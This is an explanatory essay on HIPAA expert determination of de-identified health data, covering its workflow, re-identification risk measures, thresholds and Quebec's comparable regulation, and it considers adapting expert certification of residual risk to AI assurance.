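# Expert certification of residual risk: the HIPAA model and its use for AI assurance

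## The HIPAA rule and the idea of applying it to AI

Expert determination is a procedure in United States health privacy law. A person with statistical expertise studies a set of patient data, concludes that the risk of anyone identifying a patient from it is "very small", and documents the analysis behind that conclusion. The hospital or insurer holding the data may then use or share it without being bound by the federal health privacy rule. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem, because they cannot show that a model is free of risk and have no agreed way to show that the remaining risk is small enough. One possible answer is to borrow the health-data procedure.

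### What HIPAA protects and whom it binds

Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in 1996. Under it, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the Privacy Rule in December 2000. This regulation limits what the health industry may do with patients' information. HHS's Office for Civil Rights interprets and enforces the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*.

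The rule protects information about a person's physical or mental health, care received, or payment for that care if the information identifies the person or gives a reasonable basis for doing so. HHS explains that a laboratory report or hospital bill qualifies because it includes a patient's name or other identifying details with the health data. A health plan's statement that the average age of its members is 45 does not qualify, because nobody could identify a member from the average. A phone book does not qualify either, because names and addresses alone reveal nothing about health. The same names on a clinic's patient list would reveal health information.

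The rule applies only to "covered entities" and their business associates. Covered entities are health plans, health care providers that carry out certain standard transactions electronically, and the clearinghouses that process data passing between them. Business associates are outside firms that handle protected information on a covered entity's behalf. The maker of a health app that a patient chose herself may belong to neither group, even if it holds her detailed medical history.

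HHS published amendments to the Privacy Rule in November 2026 that take effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. HHS says the amendments are meant to make access easier for patients and improve coordination of care. For instance, they cut the deadline for giving patients their own records from 30 days to 15, according to Pennic's *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026).

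### Two ways to de-identify data

Medical research and policy studies often need many patients' records but not their identities. De-identification means altering such records so that nobody can link them to the people they describe. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, calls its purpose "legal rather than technical", because the law regulates data that identify a person.

Removing names from records is not enough to prevent re-identification, which means linking a nameless record to the person it describes. Anyone who holds a list with names and some of the same details, such as a voter roll, can try to match it to the records. HHS cites estimates that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents, compared with only about 0.04% for year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code.

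The Privacy Rule treats health information as de-identified if it does not identify anyone and there is no reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to do so. A covered entity can determine this in only two ways, both set out in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the government's online text of the regulation as of July 2026.

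Safe Harbor requires the covered entity to remove a fixed list of 18 kinds of identifiers belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members: names; places smaller than a state; dates more exact than a year; telephone, fax, Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and license numbers; email, web and IP addresses; vehicle and device identifiers; fingerprints and other biometrics; full-face photographs; and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. In the 2000 census, 17 of these areas had 20,000 people or fewer, and the entity must change their digits to 000. Ages up to 89 may stay, but all older ages must go into a single group of 90 or above.

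Besides removing the listed items, the covered entity must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS reads this narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge. A hospital does not meet this requirement if it knows that a record gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university, or if it has learned that the recipient owns a table for matching the records to people. But a hospital that has only read studies on re-identification does not have actual knowledge. HHS meant this route to be simple and does not expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has the skill to re-identify people.

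Under expert determination, a person with appropriate knowledge and experience applies "generally accepted statistical and scientific principles and methods" to the data, rather than working from a fixed list. The expert must find only a very small risk that an anticipated recipient, meaning anyone the covered entity expects to receive the data, could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HHS warns that a risk assessed for one data set in one environment may not hold for the same data in another environment, or for different data in the same environment.

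The extra work can preserve more detail in the data. For example, someone studying which weeks of the year a hospital's beds are full needs admission and discharge dates. Safe Harbor requires removing those dates, but an expert may leave them in if the analysis supports it.

| | Safe Harbor | Expert determination |
|---|---|---|
| What the covered entity needs | Removal of 18 kinds of identifier | A qualified person's finding that the risk is very small |
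| What may stay in the data | Anything off the list, unless the entity knows it identifies someone | Whatever the analysis supports |
| Whose knowledge matters | The covered entity's own | The anticipated recipient's, plus reasonably available information |
| Written analysis | Not a condition of this route | Required, and open to the Office for Civil Rights on request |
| A new data set | The same list again | A new judgment, or a method the expert has already approved for such data |

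### What follows in law

The Privacy Rule no longer applies to data de-identified by either route. The hospital can share them without getting patients' permission, limiting what the recipient does with them or signing a contract, although it may insist on one. HHS's commentary, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, also allows a covered entity to create de-identified data even if it does not intend to use them itself.

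The rule still treats a "limited data set" as protected health information. Such a data set omits 16 kinds of direct identifier, such as names and telephone numbers, but may keep dates, towns and full ZIP codes. A covered entity may release it only for research, public health or health care operations, and only to a recipient who signs an agreement that includes a promise not to identify or contact the patients. An expert determination can exempt similarly detailed data from all these restrictions, so it matters a great deal whether the expert is right.

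HHS acknowledges that a patient may still come to harm even when the expert is right. It writes of data de-identified by either method: "Although the risk is very small, it is not zero". Specialists call this residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once protective measures are in place. The law nonetheless treats the data as it would if the risk were zero.

If a covered entity or business associate works out whom a de-identified record describes, the record becomes protected health information again. The Privacy Rule does not apply to a data broker outside those two groups who does the same thing, so only another law or a contract could bind the broker.

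### The parts of an expert determination

The regulation packs the whole procedure into one sentence. Anyone who wants to use it elsewhere has to find a counterpart for each of these parts:

- A qualified person. No particular degree or license makes someone an expert. The Office for Civil Rights, if it investigated, would look at the person's training and at actual experience of de-identifying health data.
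- Accepted methods. HHS prescribes no particular process. Experts draw on disclosure control, the statistical field that measures and limits what released data reveal about individuals, which grew up in government agencies such as the Census Bureau.
- An assumed recipient. The expert considers what the anticipated recipient could manage with reasonably available information, which may be much less than the most capable attacker could.
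- A threshold. "Very small" has no number attached. HHS declines to set one, either for risk in general or for k-anonymity (a common measure of how many records in a release look alike), and leaves the expert to define it for the case.
- A written analysis. The expert must document methods and results. The Office for Civil Rights can ask for the document, but the de-identification standard does not require anyone to submit it for approval before releasing the data.
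- A legal consequence. Once the determination is made, the data are outside the rule.

There is no compulsory expiry date. Some experts add one anyway, HHS notes, because computing power and the supply of outside data change.

The regulation uses the term "determination", but HHS also writes of experts who "certify" a release. A certificate here means an expert's signed statement that residual risk is below a stated level, together with the supporting analysis. It is a private judgment, with no government endorsement. Health care companies sometimes obscure that distinction. The law firm Fisher Phillips warns in *How Healthcare Organizations Must Vet AI Vendors That Overstate Their Compliance* (2026) that a vendor's "HIPAA compliant" label or seal is only a self-assessment. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission has called such labels potentially deceptive because they imply an official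 finding that does not exist. An expert determination at least comes with an analysis that officials can demand to read.

### Why the procedure appeals for AI

AI assurance is evidence and independent checking meant to justify confidence in claims about an AI system. A developer makes a claim about its model, testers or auditors gather evidence on it, and a customer or regulator decides how far to rely on the result. Claims that a model will never do something are hard to verify because testers can try many prompts (the instructions a user types in) but not all of them. Even if the model passes every test, an untested prompt could still produce the behavior.

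Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, lists de-identification by one of the two HIPAA routes among the requirements for healthcare AI, along with a duty to prevent re-identification when a developer combines data sets. Both are familiar requirements about patient data. Asking an expert to certify the trained model itself, or what people could do with it, would go further, and neither the de-identification standard nor HHS's guidance on it mentions trained AI models.

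Expert determination is an appealing model for AI because it allows for some remaining risk. Requiring zero risk would stop nearly every release of detailed patient data or of a capable AI model.

Expert certification can also be adapted to each case, because the expert can examine the particular model and the people who will have access to it. A list like Safe Harbor works best when its writers can identify the dangerous items in advance and those items are similar across data sets. AI developers keep changing their models, connecting them to new tools and releasing them to new users, so a list that fits one release could easily miss important risks in the next.

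In a certificate, a named expert also signs a judgment that the test scores show the system is safe, and gives reasoning that others can later hold against them. Test scores alone leave readers to make that judgment. It is less clear how much an expert stands to lose under HIPAA by being wrong, and the AI auditor laws of 2025 and 2026 raise the same question.

### Two different claims about a model

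The claim that a model will not reveal its training data is closer to HIPAA. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well on a large body of text, images or records. Although the parameters are not a copy of that material, the model can sometimes reproduce pieces of it. If the material included clinic notes, those pieces might describe a patient.

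A model can "reveal" training data in more than one way. It might output a passage word for word, or an outsider might study its responses to tell whether a given record was in the training data, an attack called membership inference. If all the records came from an HIV clinic, learning that someone's record was among them amounts to learning their diagnosis.

Taken literally, the claim is also absolute, whereas a HIPAA expert certifies only that a risk is very small. A certificate of the same kind could state at most that. With that change, much of the regulation's sentence still applies, because there is still a person in the data, a recipient who might learn something about that person, and outside information that might help. The expert could even use an existing mathematical tool, differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output of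 a computation. But the expert would be examining something less familiar than a table of patients, whose rows and columns a statistician can count, because a model's parameters are not organized by patient.

"This model's dangerous capabilities pose little risk" is a claim about what people could do with a model. The worry is that someone could get substantial help in causing serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. The victims need not have any connection to the training data. Evidence comes largely from capability evaluations, which test what the model can do. The results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the model's full abilities through prompting, tools or further training. A model may do poorly because it is weak or because the testers did not try hard enough.

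Under the HIPAA Privacy Rule, the expert judges how likely it is that someone identifies a patient, and the test is the same whether the record shows a broken arm or a psychiatric illness. A certificate about weapons would almost certainly also have to consider how bad the outcome would be, because a probability that people would accept for a leaked record might be far too high for an epidemic.

Outside information also affects the two risks differently. It increases the risk from patient data, because someone can identify the patient in a nameless record only by matching it against a list. It can increase or reduce the risk that a model adds through a dangerous capability. A textbook or a piece of software may supply what the model lacks, or it may already give a would-be attacker everything the model could, so the model adds little. An expert assessing a dangerous capability would therefore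 have to estimate what the attacker could have done without the model, which the HIPAA sentence does not require.

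## How an expert reaches a determination

The provision for expert determination, 45 CFR 164.514(b)(1), specifies what the expert must conclude but leaves the method almost entirely open. HHS describes the usual method in guidance that Congress ordered in 2009 and that draws on a March 2010 workshop of practitioners in Washington. The guidance came out on November 26, 2012, according to *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (Dissent, 2012), a privacy blog post published the next day.

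### The wording of the rule

The expert must have "appropriate knowledge of and experience with" de-identification methods. Knowledge and experience are separate requirements. A statistician who knows the theory may never have worked on a real data set, and a physician may have used the same records for decades without knowing how to measure the risk in them. HHS expects experts to come from statistics, mathematics and other sciences.

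The methods must be "generally accepted", but the regulation does not list any. HHS refers readers to a 1994 report on disclosure control, written by a committee of federal statisticians and revised by another committee in 2005. The phrase "generally accepted" seems to give officials a reason to reject a technique that only its inventor uses, but the regulation does not specify who decides what the profession accepts.

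Using these methods, the expert must determine that there is only a "very small" risk that the information "could be used" to identify someone. Because "could be used" refers to ability, a recipient with no wish to identify patients still adds to the risk if the data would make it easy. HHS also ties the acceptable level of risk to what the recipient is able to do.

The expert has to consider the data "alone or in combination with other reasonably available information". A file that identifies nobody by itself can therefore fail because of a list someone else publishes. The word "reasonably" limits the search, since an expert who had to assume the recipient owned every hospital's records could approve very little. The regulation does not define the word, but in its examples HHS considers whether a source is public, who is allowed to use it and how much it costs.

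The expert considers only the risk that an "anticipated recipient" could identify someone from the data. If a hospital plans to give a file to one university team that will keep it on a secure server, the expert can consider that team's skills and the other data it holds. If the hospital plans to post the same file on a website, almost anyone is an anticipated recipient. However, the Privacy Rule does not stop the university team from passing the file on once the data count as de-identified. An expert who relies on the file staying with the team therefore needs another reason to believe it will, such as a contract.

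The test covers only the risk that the recipient might identify "a subject of the information", which normally means a patient. It does not cover the risk that someone will identify the treating physician. A physician's name might still matter to the expert as a clue to a patient's identity, for instance if the physician works in a small town where most of the patients also live.

Finally, the expert must document "the methods and results of the analysis", so a signature under a bare conclusion is not enough. California's health and human services agency has published a form for its own staff, CHHS's *Appendix A*. The form begins with the reason for the release and the reason that the data do not meet Safe Harbor, for example because they include counts by county or by month. The writer then records the result of five steps:

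1. whether the data contain personal characteristics
2. a check on the counts and the populations behind them
3. an assessment of the potential risk
4. any statistical masking
5. the expert's review

### The usual workflow

Before the expert can begin, the hospital has to explain what its data mean. HHS warns that abbreviations known to only a few employees can lead people to delete harmless details or leave identifying ones in. Someone from outside the hospital may be unable to tell whether an entry such as "5/97" is a date or a ratio.

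HHS then describes a cycle, which it takes from what practitioners told it:

1. The expert evaluates how far the anticipated recipients could identify people in the data.
2. The expert advises the covered entity on methods that would reduce the risk.
3. The expert applies the methods that the entity's data managers accept. These are the officials responsible for its information systems.
4. The expert evaluates the changed data to confirm that the risk is now very small.

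If the expert or the data managers are not satisfied, they repeat the process. Suppose a hospital wants to release bed occupancy data with exact admission dates and five-digit ZIP codes. The expert finds the combination too risky and suggests giving only the month of admission. The managers reply that this would make the data useless for their purpose, but they could do without ZIP codes. The expert removes the ZIP codes, keeps the dates and measures the risk again.

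Agreement between them is not enough to meet the legal standard. HHS says the usefulness of the data has no bearing on whether the risk is very small, so if every useful version is too risky, the expert should not approve any of them. But the expert also decides what "very small" means for the case. The main limit on the bargaining is therefore the expert's judgment, and a later investigator would have only the written analysis to judge it by.

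### Deciding which details are risky

HHS offers three principles as a starting point for judging how easily a detail could identify someone. It adapted them from a 2010 article by Bradley Malin, who organized the workshop, and two co-authors.

Replicability is how consistently a detail recurs in connection with the same person. A birth date is the same in every record, but a blood glucose level changes from one test to the next, so a reading in one file will often not match a reading in another.

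Data source availability covers whether an outside source contains the detail together with a name, and who may use that source. Birth, death and marriage registries often make names and demographic details public, but laboratory results rarely leave the health care system with a name attached.

Distinguishability is how far a record's details set a person apart. In HHS's example, full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code together single out over half of US residents, while a coarser version of the same details singles out about 0.04%. Safe Harbor forbids the full combination and normally allows the coarser one. In a country of more than 300 million, however, 0.04% is still more than 120,000 people.

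A detail poses the most risk when it scores high on all three. The number of minutes between a patient's doses may be unique in the hospital, but HHS counts such details as lower risk because very few people have another record to compare them with. The risk could be higher if the anticipated recipient had such a record, for example because it also runs the hospital's pharmacy system.

A recipient can put a name to a record only if the record stands out, another source contains names, and there is a way to match the two. In HHS's example, a hospital's table has no names but gives each patient's age, sex and ZIP code, and a voter list gives names with birth dates, sex and ZIP codes. Someone could use the shared details to match most of the records. The first patient in the table is too young to vote, so the voter list has no matching entry. HHS cautions that the lack of a ready source of names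 today makes identification harder but does not show that the data will stay protected.

HHS also gives an example of an expert assessing demographic details. The expert first notes that birth date and sex are stable, whereas a ZIP code changes when someone moves. The expert then identifies public registries as the most likely source of names. Some combinations of details are unique, such as an Asian man born in January 1915 and living in a particular five-digit ZIP code, while a white woman born in March 1972 and living in another ZIP code may share her details with others. Finally, the expert checks how easily the recipient could get the registries. Voter lists are free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so HHS says an expert may judge the same kind of data riskier in North Carolina.

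The price of the Wisconsin list would deter a curious neighbor but matter much less to a company that buys personal data every week, so an expert assessing a release to such a company should probably treat the list as available. The price could also fall before a certificate expires.

Sometimes the expert does not know how many people share a set of details. HHS describes a hypothetical data set with one 25-year-old man from a certain region. Five men of that age live there, but no available source gives the figure, so the expert assumes that the patient is the only one and recommends removing the record. This is cautious, because a match is certain only if a person is unique in both the data and the population. The researchers therefore lose a record that they could safely have kept.

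### Changing the data

If the risk is too high, the expert can alter the data in three main ways. Suppression deletes a whole column, such as ZIP code, a whole record, such as that of the only person in a county who earns over $500,000, or a single entry, such as "President of the local university". Generalization makes a value less exact, for example by turning an age into an age range. Perturbation replaces a value with a different one that is just as exact.

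HHS applies all three to the same four invented patients. The table below combines its versions. An asterisk marks a ZIP code digit the expert has removed.

| Diagnosis | Original | Suppression | Generalization | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 15, male, 00000 | (deleted), male, 00000 | Under 21, male, 0000* | 16, male, 00002 |
| Influenza | 21, female, 00001 | 21, female, 00001 | 21 to 34, female, 0000* | 20, female, 00000 |
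| Broken arm | 36, male, 10000 | 36, male, (deleted) | 35 to 44, male, 1000* | 34, male, 10000 |
| Acid reflux | 91, female, 10001 | (deleted), female, (deleted) | 45 and over, female, 1000* | 93, female, 10003 |

Each method damages the data differently. Suppression prevents a researcher from calculating the average age of the four patients. Perturbation leaves the average at exactly 40.75 but makes every individual age wrong. It is usually meant to preserve such overall figures, but it could mislead a researcher who needs to know whether a particular patient was an adult.

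The generalized records are vaguer, but all four still differ from one another. Whether that is a problem depends on the population. The first record identifies someone if he is the only boy or young man living in the area covered by 0000*, but not if thousands live there.

HHS combines generalization and suppression to make the records match in pairs. It deletes the sex field, groups the ages into under 30 and over 30, and removes the last ZIP digit. Two records then read "under 30, 0000*" and two read "over 30, 1000*". This version is k-anonymous with k equal to 2, meaning every record shares its identifying details with at least one other. HHS stresses that it chose 2 only to keep the example simple, and that a real value should depend on the recipient.

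HHS uses these tables to explain methods and does not say the records would pass. But if the analysis supported it, an expert could approve details that Safe Harbor forbids, such as the five-digit ZIP codes and the age over 89 in the perturbed version.

Codes are another example. Researchers often need to link a patient's records without knowing who the patient is. A hash function can make a code for this by turning a name or number into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. Without a secret key, though, a recipient can run a list of known names through the same function and look for matches. HHS treats a code made without a key as an identifier under Safe Harbor. An expert can approve codes made from patient information if the data as a whole meet the test and the hospital keeps the keys secret.

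The expert also has to check whether the data could be combined with other releases, including earlier versions of the same data, to identify a patient. HHS gives the example of an expert who prepares two files for researchers with different needs. One has detailed locations and five-year age ranges, and the other has ages in days and only rough locations. Each file may be safe by itself, but anyone who could join them would have each patient's exact location and exact age. The expert can certify both files only after concluding that nobody could combine them to identify a patient, or can require a contract as an additional safeguard.

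### What the rule leaves open

The regulation leaves open the expert's qualifications, the threshold and any expiry date. It also does not require the covered entity to publish the written analysis or show it to patients or recipients. Only the Office for Civil Rights can ask for it. How much oversight experts have depends partly on who pays them and who can hold them liable.

A data use agreement, a contract in which the recipient might promise to let only certain people see the data or not to identify anyone, is also optional. HHS allows the expert to count such limits among the measures that reduce risk, but says an agreement cannot replace any part of the determination.

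HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* does not bind anyone in the way the regulation does. The department lists it in an online database, with a disclaimer that the database's contents lack the force of law unless a statute or contract gives them that force. A hospital and its expert could therefore depart from the HHS workflow and still comply if they met the regulation's conditions.

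There is little sign that HHS revised any of this in 2025 or 2026. It last reviewed the guidance page on February 3, 2025, but the page still lists figures from the 2010 census as expected "in the near future". The Privacy Rule amendments of November 2026 deal with matters other than the test for de-identification. *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) describes a shorter deadline for giving patients their records, free access through patient portals, an end to the form on which patients acknowledge a privacy notice, and new permission to share records with social services agencies. *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) covers the rules for apps.

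### Certificates that expire

An expert who sets an expiry date on a certificate estimates how computing power and access to outside data are likely to change, then chooses a period during which the data should remain reasonably protected. Later events can make this forecast wrong. For example, a state could make its voter list free a month after the expert signs.

Suppose an expert gives a two-year certificate for a file that a hospital sends to a research company every month. The certificate lapses after 24 files. HHS says that the hospital then needs an expert to examine whether current conditions require different treatment for future files.

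The lapse does not affect the 24 files that the company already has. HHS states that the end of the period does not mean that data already released are no longer adequately protected. The Privacy Rule also stopped applying to those files when the hospital released them as de-identified, and the company may have copied them or passed them on. Neither the regulation's sentence nor the guidance provides a way to recall them.

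An expiry date on a determination by itself protects patients only from later releases. A contract could also cover files already released, if it required the company to return or destroy them on a certain date. An expert who doubts that the data will be safe in ten years should therefore remove more detail or insist on such a contract before the release.

### Quebec's version

Quebec's *Regulation respecting the anonymization of personal information* (Gouvernement du Québec, 2024) sets out a similar procedure and fills some of the gaps that HHS left. It covers all kinds of personal information, not only health data, and applies to public bodies, businesses and, to some extent, professional orders. Under Quebec law, these organizations must destroy or anonymize personal information once they have achieved the purpose for which they collected it. A public body may use the anonymized information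 in the public interest, and a business may use it for "serious and legitimate purposes".

The organization must decide on those purposes before it starts. It removes everything that directly identifies people and makes a preliminary analysis of the remaining risk. It then chooses techniques that follow "generally accepted best practices", adds reasonable security measures, applies them all and analyzes the risk again. A person "qualified in the field" must supervise the process.

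| | HIPAA expert determination | Quebec regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the qualified person | Determines the risk and documents the analysis | Supervises the organization's work |
| Acceptable residual risk | "Very small", with no number | "Very low", with no number |
| Who might identify people | An anticipated recipient | Anyone, considering the effort, resources and expertise needed |
| Later reassessment | Optional | Required periodically |
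| Records | Methods and results of the analysis | A register of the data, purposes, techniques, security measures and dates of analysis |
| If a later analysis finds too much risk | No provision | The information is no longer considered anonymized |

Quebec's analysis must consider three criteria: the inability to single out a person in a data set (individualization), to connect data sets about the same person (correlation), and to work out personal information from other available information (inference).

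The inference criterion goes beyond the wording of HIPAA's standard, which is about identifying a person. Suppose that both patients in HHS's "under 30, 0000*" pair had diabetes. A neighbor who knew that a teenager was in the data, and that only those two records matched him, would learn that he had diabetes without knowing which record was his. HHS mentions only in passing that a recipient might infer sensitive knowledge, and an expert could give that risk little weight, but a Quebec organization has to consider it.

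Like HHS, Quebec does not require an organization to show that the residual risk is zero. But the same section requires that it be reasonably foreseeable that the information "irreversibly" no longer identifies anyone. These provisions are consistent only if "irreversibly" describes a well-founded expectation rather than a guarantee. The regulation supports that reading, since it also sets out what happens when the expectation proves wrong.

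An organization must update its analysis periodically, paying particular attention to new technology that could help someone identify people. The regulation lets the organization set the interval, based on the residual risk it last found and on factors such as the nature of the information and how hard identification would be. If the updated analysis no longer shows a very low risk, the information loses its anonymized status, even if nobody has identified anyone. By contrast, a HIPAA certificate can lapse without affecting the status of data already released.

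Organizations have had to keep the register since January 1, 2025. It shows what an organization has anonymized and when it last checked the risk, which would help an inspector find outdated analyses. The regulation does not require organizations to publish the register or get approval before using the data, and it does not define who is "qualified in the field".

Reassessment also protects data the organization still holds better than data it has shared. If an organization finds that an old data set has become risky, it can stop using its own copy or anonymize it again. The regulation does not require it to warn recipients or retrieve their copies.

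## How re-identification risk is measured

HHS sets no number for a "very small" risk, so an expert who wants one needs a way to measure the risk and a threshold to compare it with. The expert usually starts by counting how many records in the data look alike, then turns the counts into a probability. The expert may adjust this probability for how likely anyone is to try to identify a patient before comparing it with a threshold such as 0.09.

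### Quasi-identifiers and uniqueness

A hospital preparing data for release first deletes direct identifiers, such as names and telephone numbers, or replaces them with codes. Most of the remaining risk comes from quasi-identifiers, which are details that an outsider might already know about a patient and could combine to single the patient out, such as birth date, sex and postcode. Profession, languages spoken and admission dates can also be quasi-identifiers.

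Khaled El Emam, a health data researcher in Ottawa, and Bradley Malin explain how to choose the details to include when measuring re-identification risk in the Institute of Medicine's *Concepts and Methods for De-identifying Clinical Trial Data* (2015). Their criteria are much the same as HHS's three principles. In one procedure they suggest, two analysts classify the details separately and then calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of their agreement. If kappa is above 0.8, the analysts settle the remaining disagreements themselves. Otherwise, a larger group decides.

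The list should also include details from which a quasi-identifier can be inferred. The Ontario privacy commissioner's *De-identification Guidelines for Structured Data* (2016) gives the example of a graduation date, which could be used to estimate a person's age. Leaving a quasi-identifier off the list can make every later risk estimate too low, because records that match on the listed details may differ on the missing one.

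Records that share all their quasi-identifier values form a matching group, which statisticians call an equivalence class. A record alone in its group is a sample unique. If nobody else in the population has those values, the person is a population unique. The 25-year-old man in HHS's example was the only one in the data but one of five in his region, so he was a sample unique but not a population unique. In a very small sample, every record may be unique even though many people outside it share each patient's values. The hospital can count the sample uniques in its own table, but it usually has to estimate how many of those are population uniques.

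k-anonymity, which HHS illustrated with matching pairs of records, sets k as the minimum size of a matching group. El Emam and Dankar (2008), in *Protecting Privacy Using k-Anonymity*, reported that 5 was a common recommendation, that few organizations used a higher value, and that values above 15 were quite rare.

### Three measures of risk

Suppose a clinic releases the records of ten patients, chosen at random from the people of one village. Sex and age band are the only quasi-identifiers.

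| Matching group | Records in the data | People in the village | 1 ÷ records | 1 ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 30 to 39 | 5 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Men aged 60 to 69 | 3 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Men aged 70 to 79 | 2 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Prosecutor risk is the chance that an attacker who knows a certain person is in the data will pick out that person's record. The name comes from imagining the attacker as a prosecutor looking for a defendant. If the defendant is a 72-year-old man, two records match him and the attacker can't tell which is his, so the chance is 1/2. In general, prosecutor risk is 1/f, where f is the number of records in the matching group. In k-anonymous data it is at most 1/k, because every group has at least k records.

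Journalist risk applies when the attacker does not know who is in the data and is content to identify anyone, perhaps to embarrass the clinic. It is 1/F, where F is the number of people in the population who match the record. If the attacker picks one of the two records of men in their seventies, it could belong to any of 20 villagers, so the chance of naming the right one is 1/20. The answer is the same if the attacker starts with one of those villagers. The chance that he is in the data is 2/20, and if he is, the chance of picking his record is 1/2, so the overall chance is 1/20.

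Marketer risk is the average chance of a correct match over all the records. It applies to an attacker who wants to identify as many people as possible and does not mind some mistakes. Suppose the attacker has a list of the ten patients' names, ages and sexes. The five women's records each have a 1/5 chance of a correct match, so together they add one expected match. The other two groups also add one each, for a total of three expected matches out of ten, or a marketer risk of 0.3. If the attacker has a register of the whole village instead of a list of patients, the expected number of correct matches falls from 3 to 0.3.

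The average risk can be low even when one patient is easy to identify. In one of the Institute of Medicine's examples, replacing year of birth with decade of birth cut the average risk from 0.59 to 0.33, but the maximum stayed at 1 because at least one record was still unique. El Emam and Malin recommend using the maximum for public releases because an attacker looking for publicity will choose the easiest target. For a release to a known recipient, they prefer a "strict average", an average with a cap on the risk of any single record. The cap is usually 0.33, which rules out groups of one or two matching records, although IPC Ontario also allowed 0.5.

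The choice between prosecutor and journalist risk affects how much detail remains in the data. El Emam and Dankar describe a data custodian with 14 records who wants a risk of no more than 0.5. Making the data 2-anonymous requires ten-year age bands and the deletion of three records. But the smallest matching group in the population has four people, so the journalist risk is only 0.25. If the custodian could consult the population register, five-year bands with no deletions would meet the 0.5 limit.

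Custodians seldom have such a register. El Emam and Dankar cite a cost of at least $150,000 to build one for a single profession in Canada. Canadian law also restricts the use of voter lists, though an attacker might ignore it.

Statisticians can estimate the population counts from the sample instead. El Emam and Dankar tested this on lists of Ontario physicians, veterans with spinal cord injuries or disease, and fatal car crashes, each with about 24,000 to 101,000 records. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of nine sizes. k-anonymity consistently removed more detail than the journalist scenario required, most of all in small samples. The method that kept the risk closest to the target was a statistical test of whether enough people in the population matched each group. It also preserved more detail than k-anonymity did.

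Keeping the extra detail is only safe if the attacker does not know who is in the data. Parents who signed a consent form know that their child took part in a drug-use survey, and patients sometimes announce on social media that they have joined a trial. IPC Ontario's 2016 guidelines used prosecutor risk throughout, even though this meant losing detail.

### Allowing for the chance of an attack

The three measures give the chance of success if somebody tries. El Emam's contextual formula also includes the chance that somebody will:

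P(re-identification) = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt)

The expert multiplies the probability that someone attempts re-identification by the probability that an attempt succeeds. The chance of success is calculated from the groups of matching records. The chance of an attempt depends on the recipient's security, contract, motives and skills. A hospital can therefore reduce the calculated risk by making the data less precise, choosing a more trustworthy recipient or imposing a stricter contract.

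For a public release, IPC Ontario sets P(attempt) to 1. For a release to a known recipient, the expert estimates the chances of three events and uses the highest as P(attempt).

One is that the recipient deliberately tries to identify patients. IPC Ontario supplied these values in 2016, citing El Emam's book on de-identification:

| Recipient's privacy and security controls | Low motive and capacity | Medium | High |
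|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Low | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An analyst may also recognize someone in the data by accident. If a share p of the population has the condition in the data and the analyst knows m people, the chance that none of them has it is (1 − p)^m, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^m. IPC Ontario suggested using 150 to 190 friends for m. If the condition affects one person in 100, an analyst with 150 friends has a 0.78 probability of knowing someone who has it.

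The last is a data breach at the recipient. El Emam and Malin take its probability from surveys in which 19% of health care organizations in 2010 and 27% in 2012 had suffered a breach within the previous year.

Using the highest of the three probabilities is simple but can understate the overall risk. If the three events were independent and each had a probability of 0.2, the chance of at least one would be 0.49.

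### Where 0.09 comes from

Statistical agencies have long refused to publish a count in a table if it falls below a minimum number of people. A health department might leave a cell blank if it would show that only two men in a county have a certain disease. El Emam and Malin treat this minimum as the size of a matching group, so dividing 1 by it gives a maximum risk of re-identification.

| Minimum count | Implied maximum risk | Where agencies have used it |
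|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | Some public health offices, including for HIV/AIDS data |
| 5 | 0.20 | The most common choice, including for abortion data |
| 11 | 0.09 | United States |
| 20 | 0.05 | Canada |
| 25 | 0.04 | The largest minimum in El Emam and Malin's review |

The 0.09 threshold is 1/11, rounded down. El Emam and Malin write that there is "no agreed-upon threshold", even for very sensitive data. An expert can defend 0.09 on the grounds that other organizations have accepted it, but another expert could cite precedents for 0.2 or 0.05.

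Ontario's privacy commissioner turned these precedents into official guidance in 2016, suggesting a limit of 10% if identification would be a minor invasion of privacy, 7.5% for a medium one and 5% for a serious one. The newest edition, *De-Identification Guidelines for Structured Data* (Government of Ontario, 2025), came out in October. Its limits range from 9% for a minor invasion to 5% for a serious one, according to the law firm BLG's summary, *De-identification of personal information and the new IPC Ontario guidelines* (2025). The commissioner also expects organizations to reassess the risk, typically every two or three years.

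BLG reports the same 5% to 9% range in the international standard ISO/IEC 27559. The standard, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, includes threshold benchmarks in an annex. In its *Re-identification risk threshold literature review* (ehealthinformation.ca), El Emam's laboratory calls the standard a strong precedent for such thresholds.

These precedents are not fully independent. *Nouveau guide officiel ontarien sur l'anonymisation des renseignements personnels* (Palisson, 2026), a critique by a Canadian privacy specialist, reports that the 2016 Ontario guidelines drew largely on El Emam's methodology and that El Emam is also a main author of the 2025 edition. More importantly, a precedent shows what risk an organization accepted, not how many patients were later identified.

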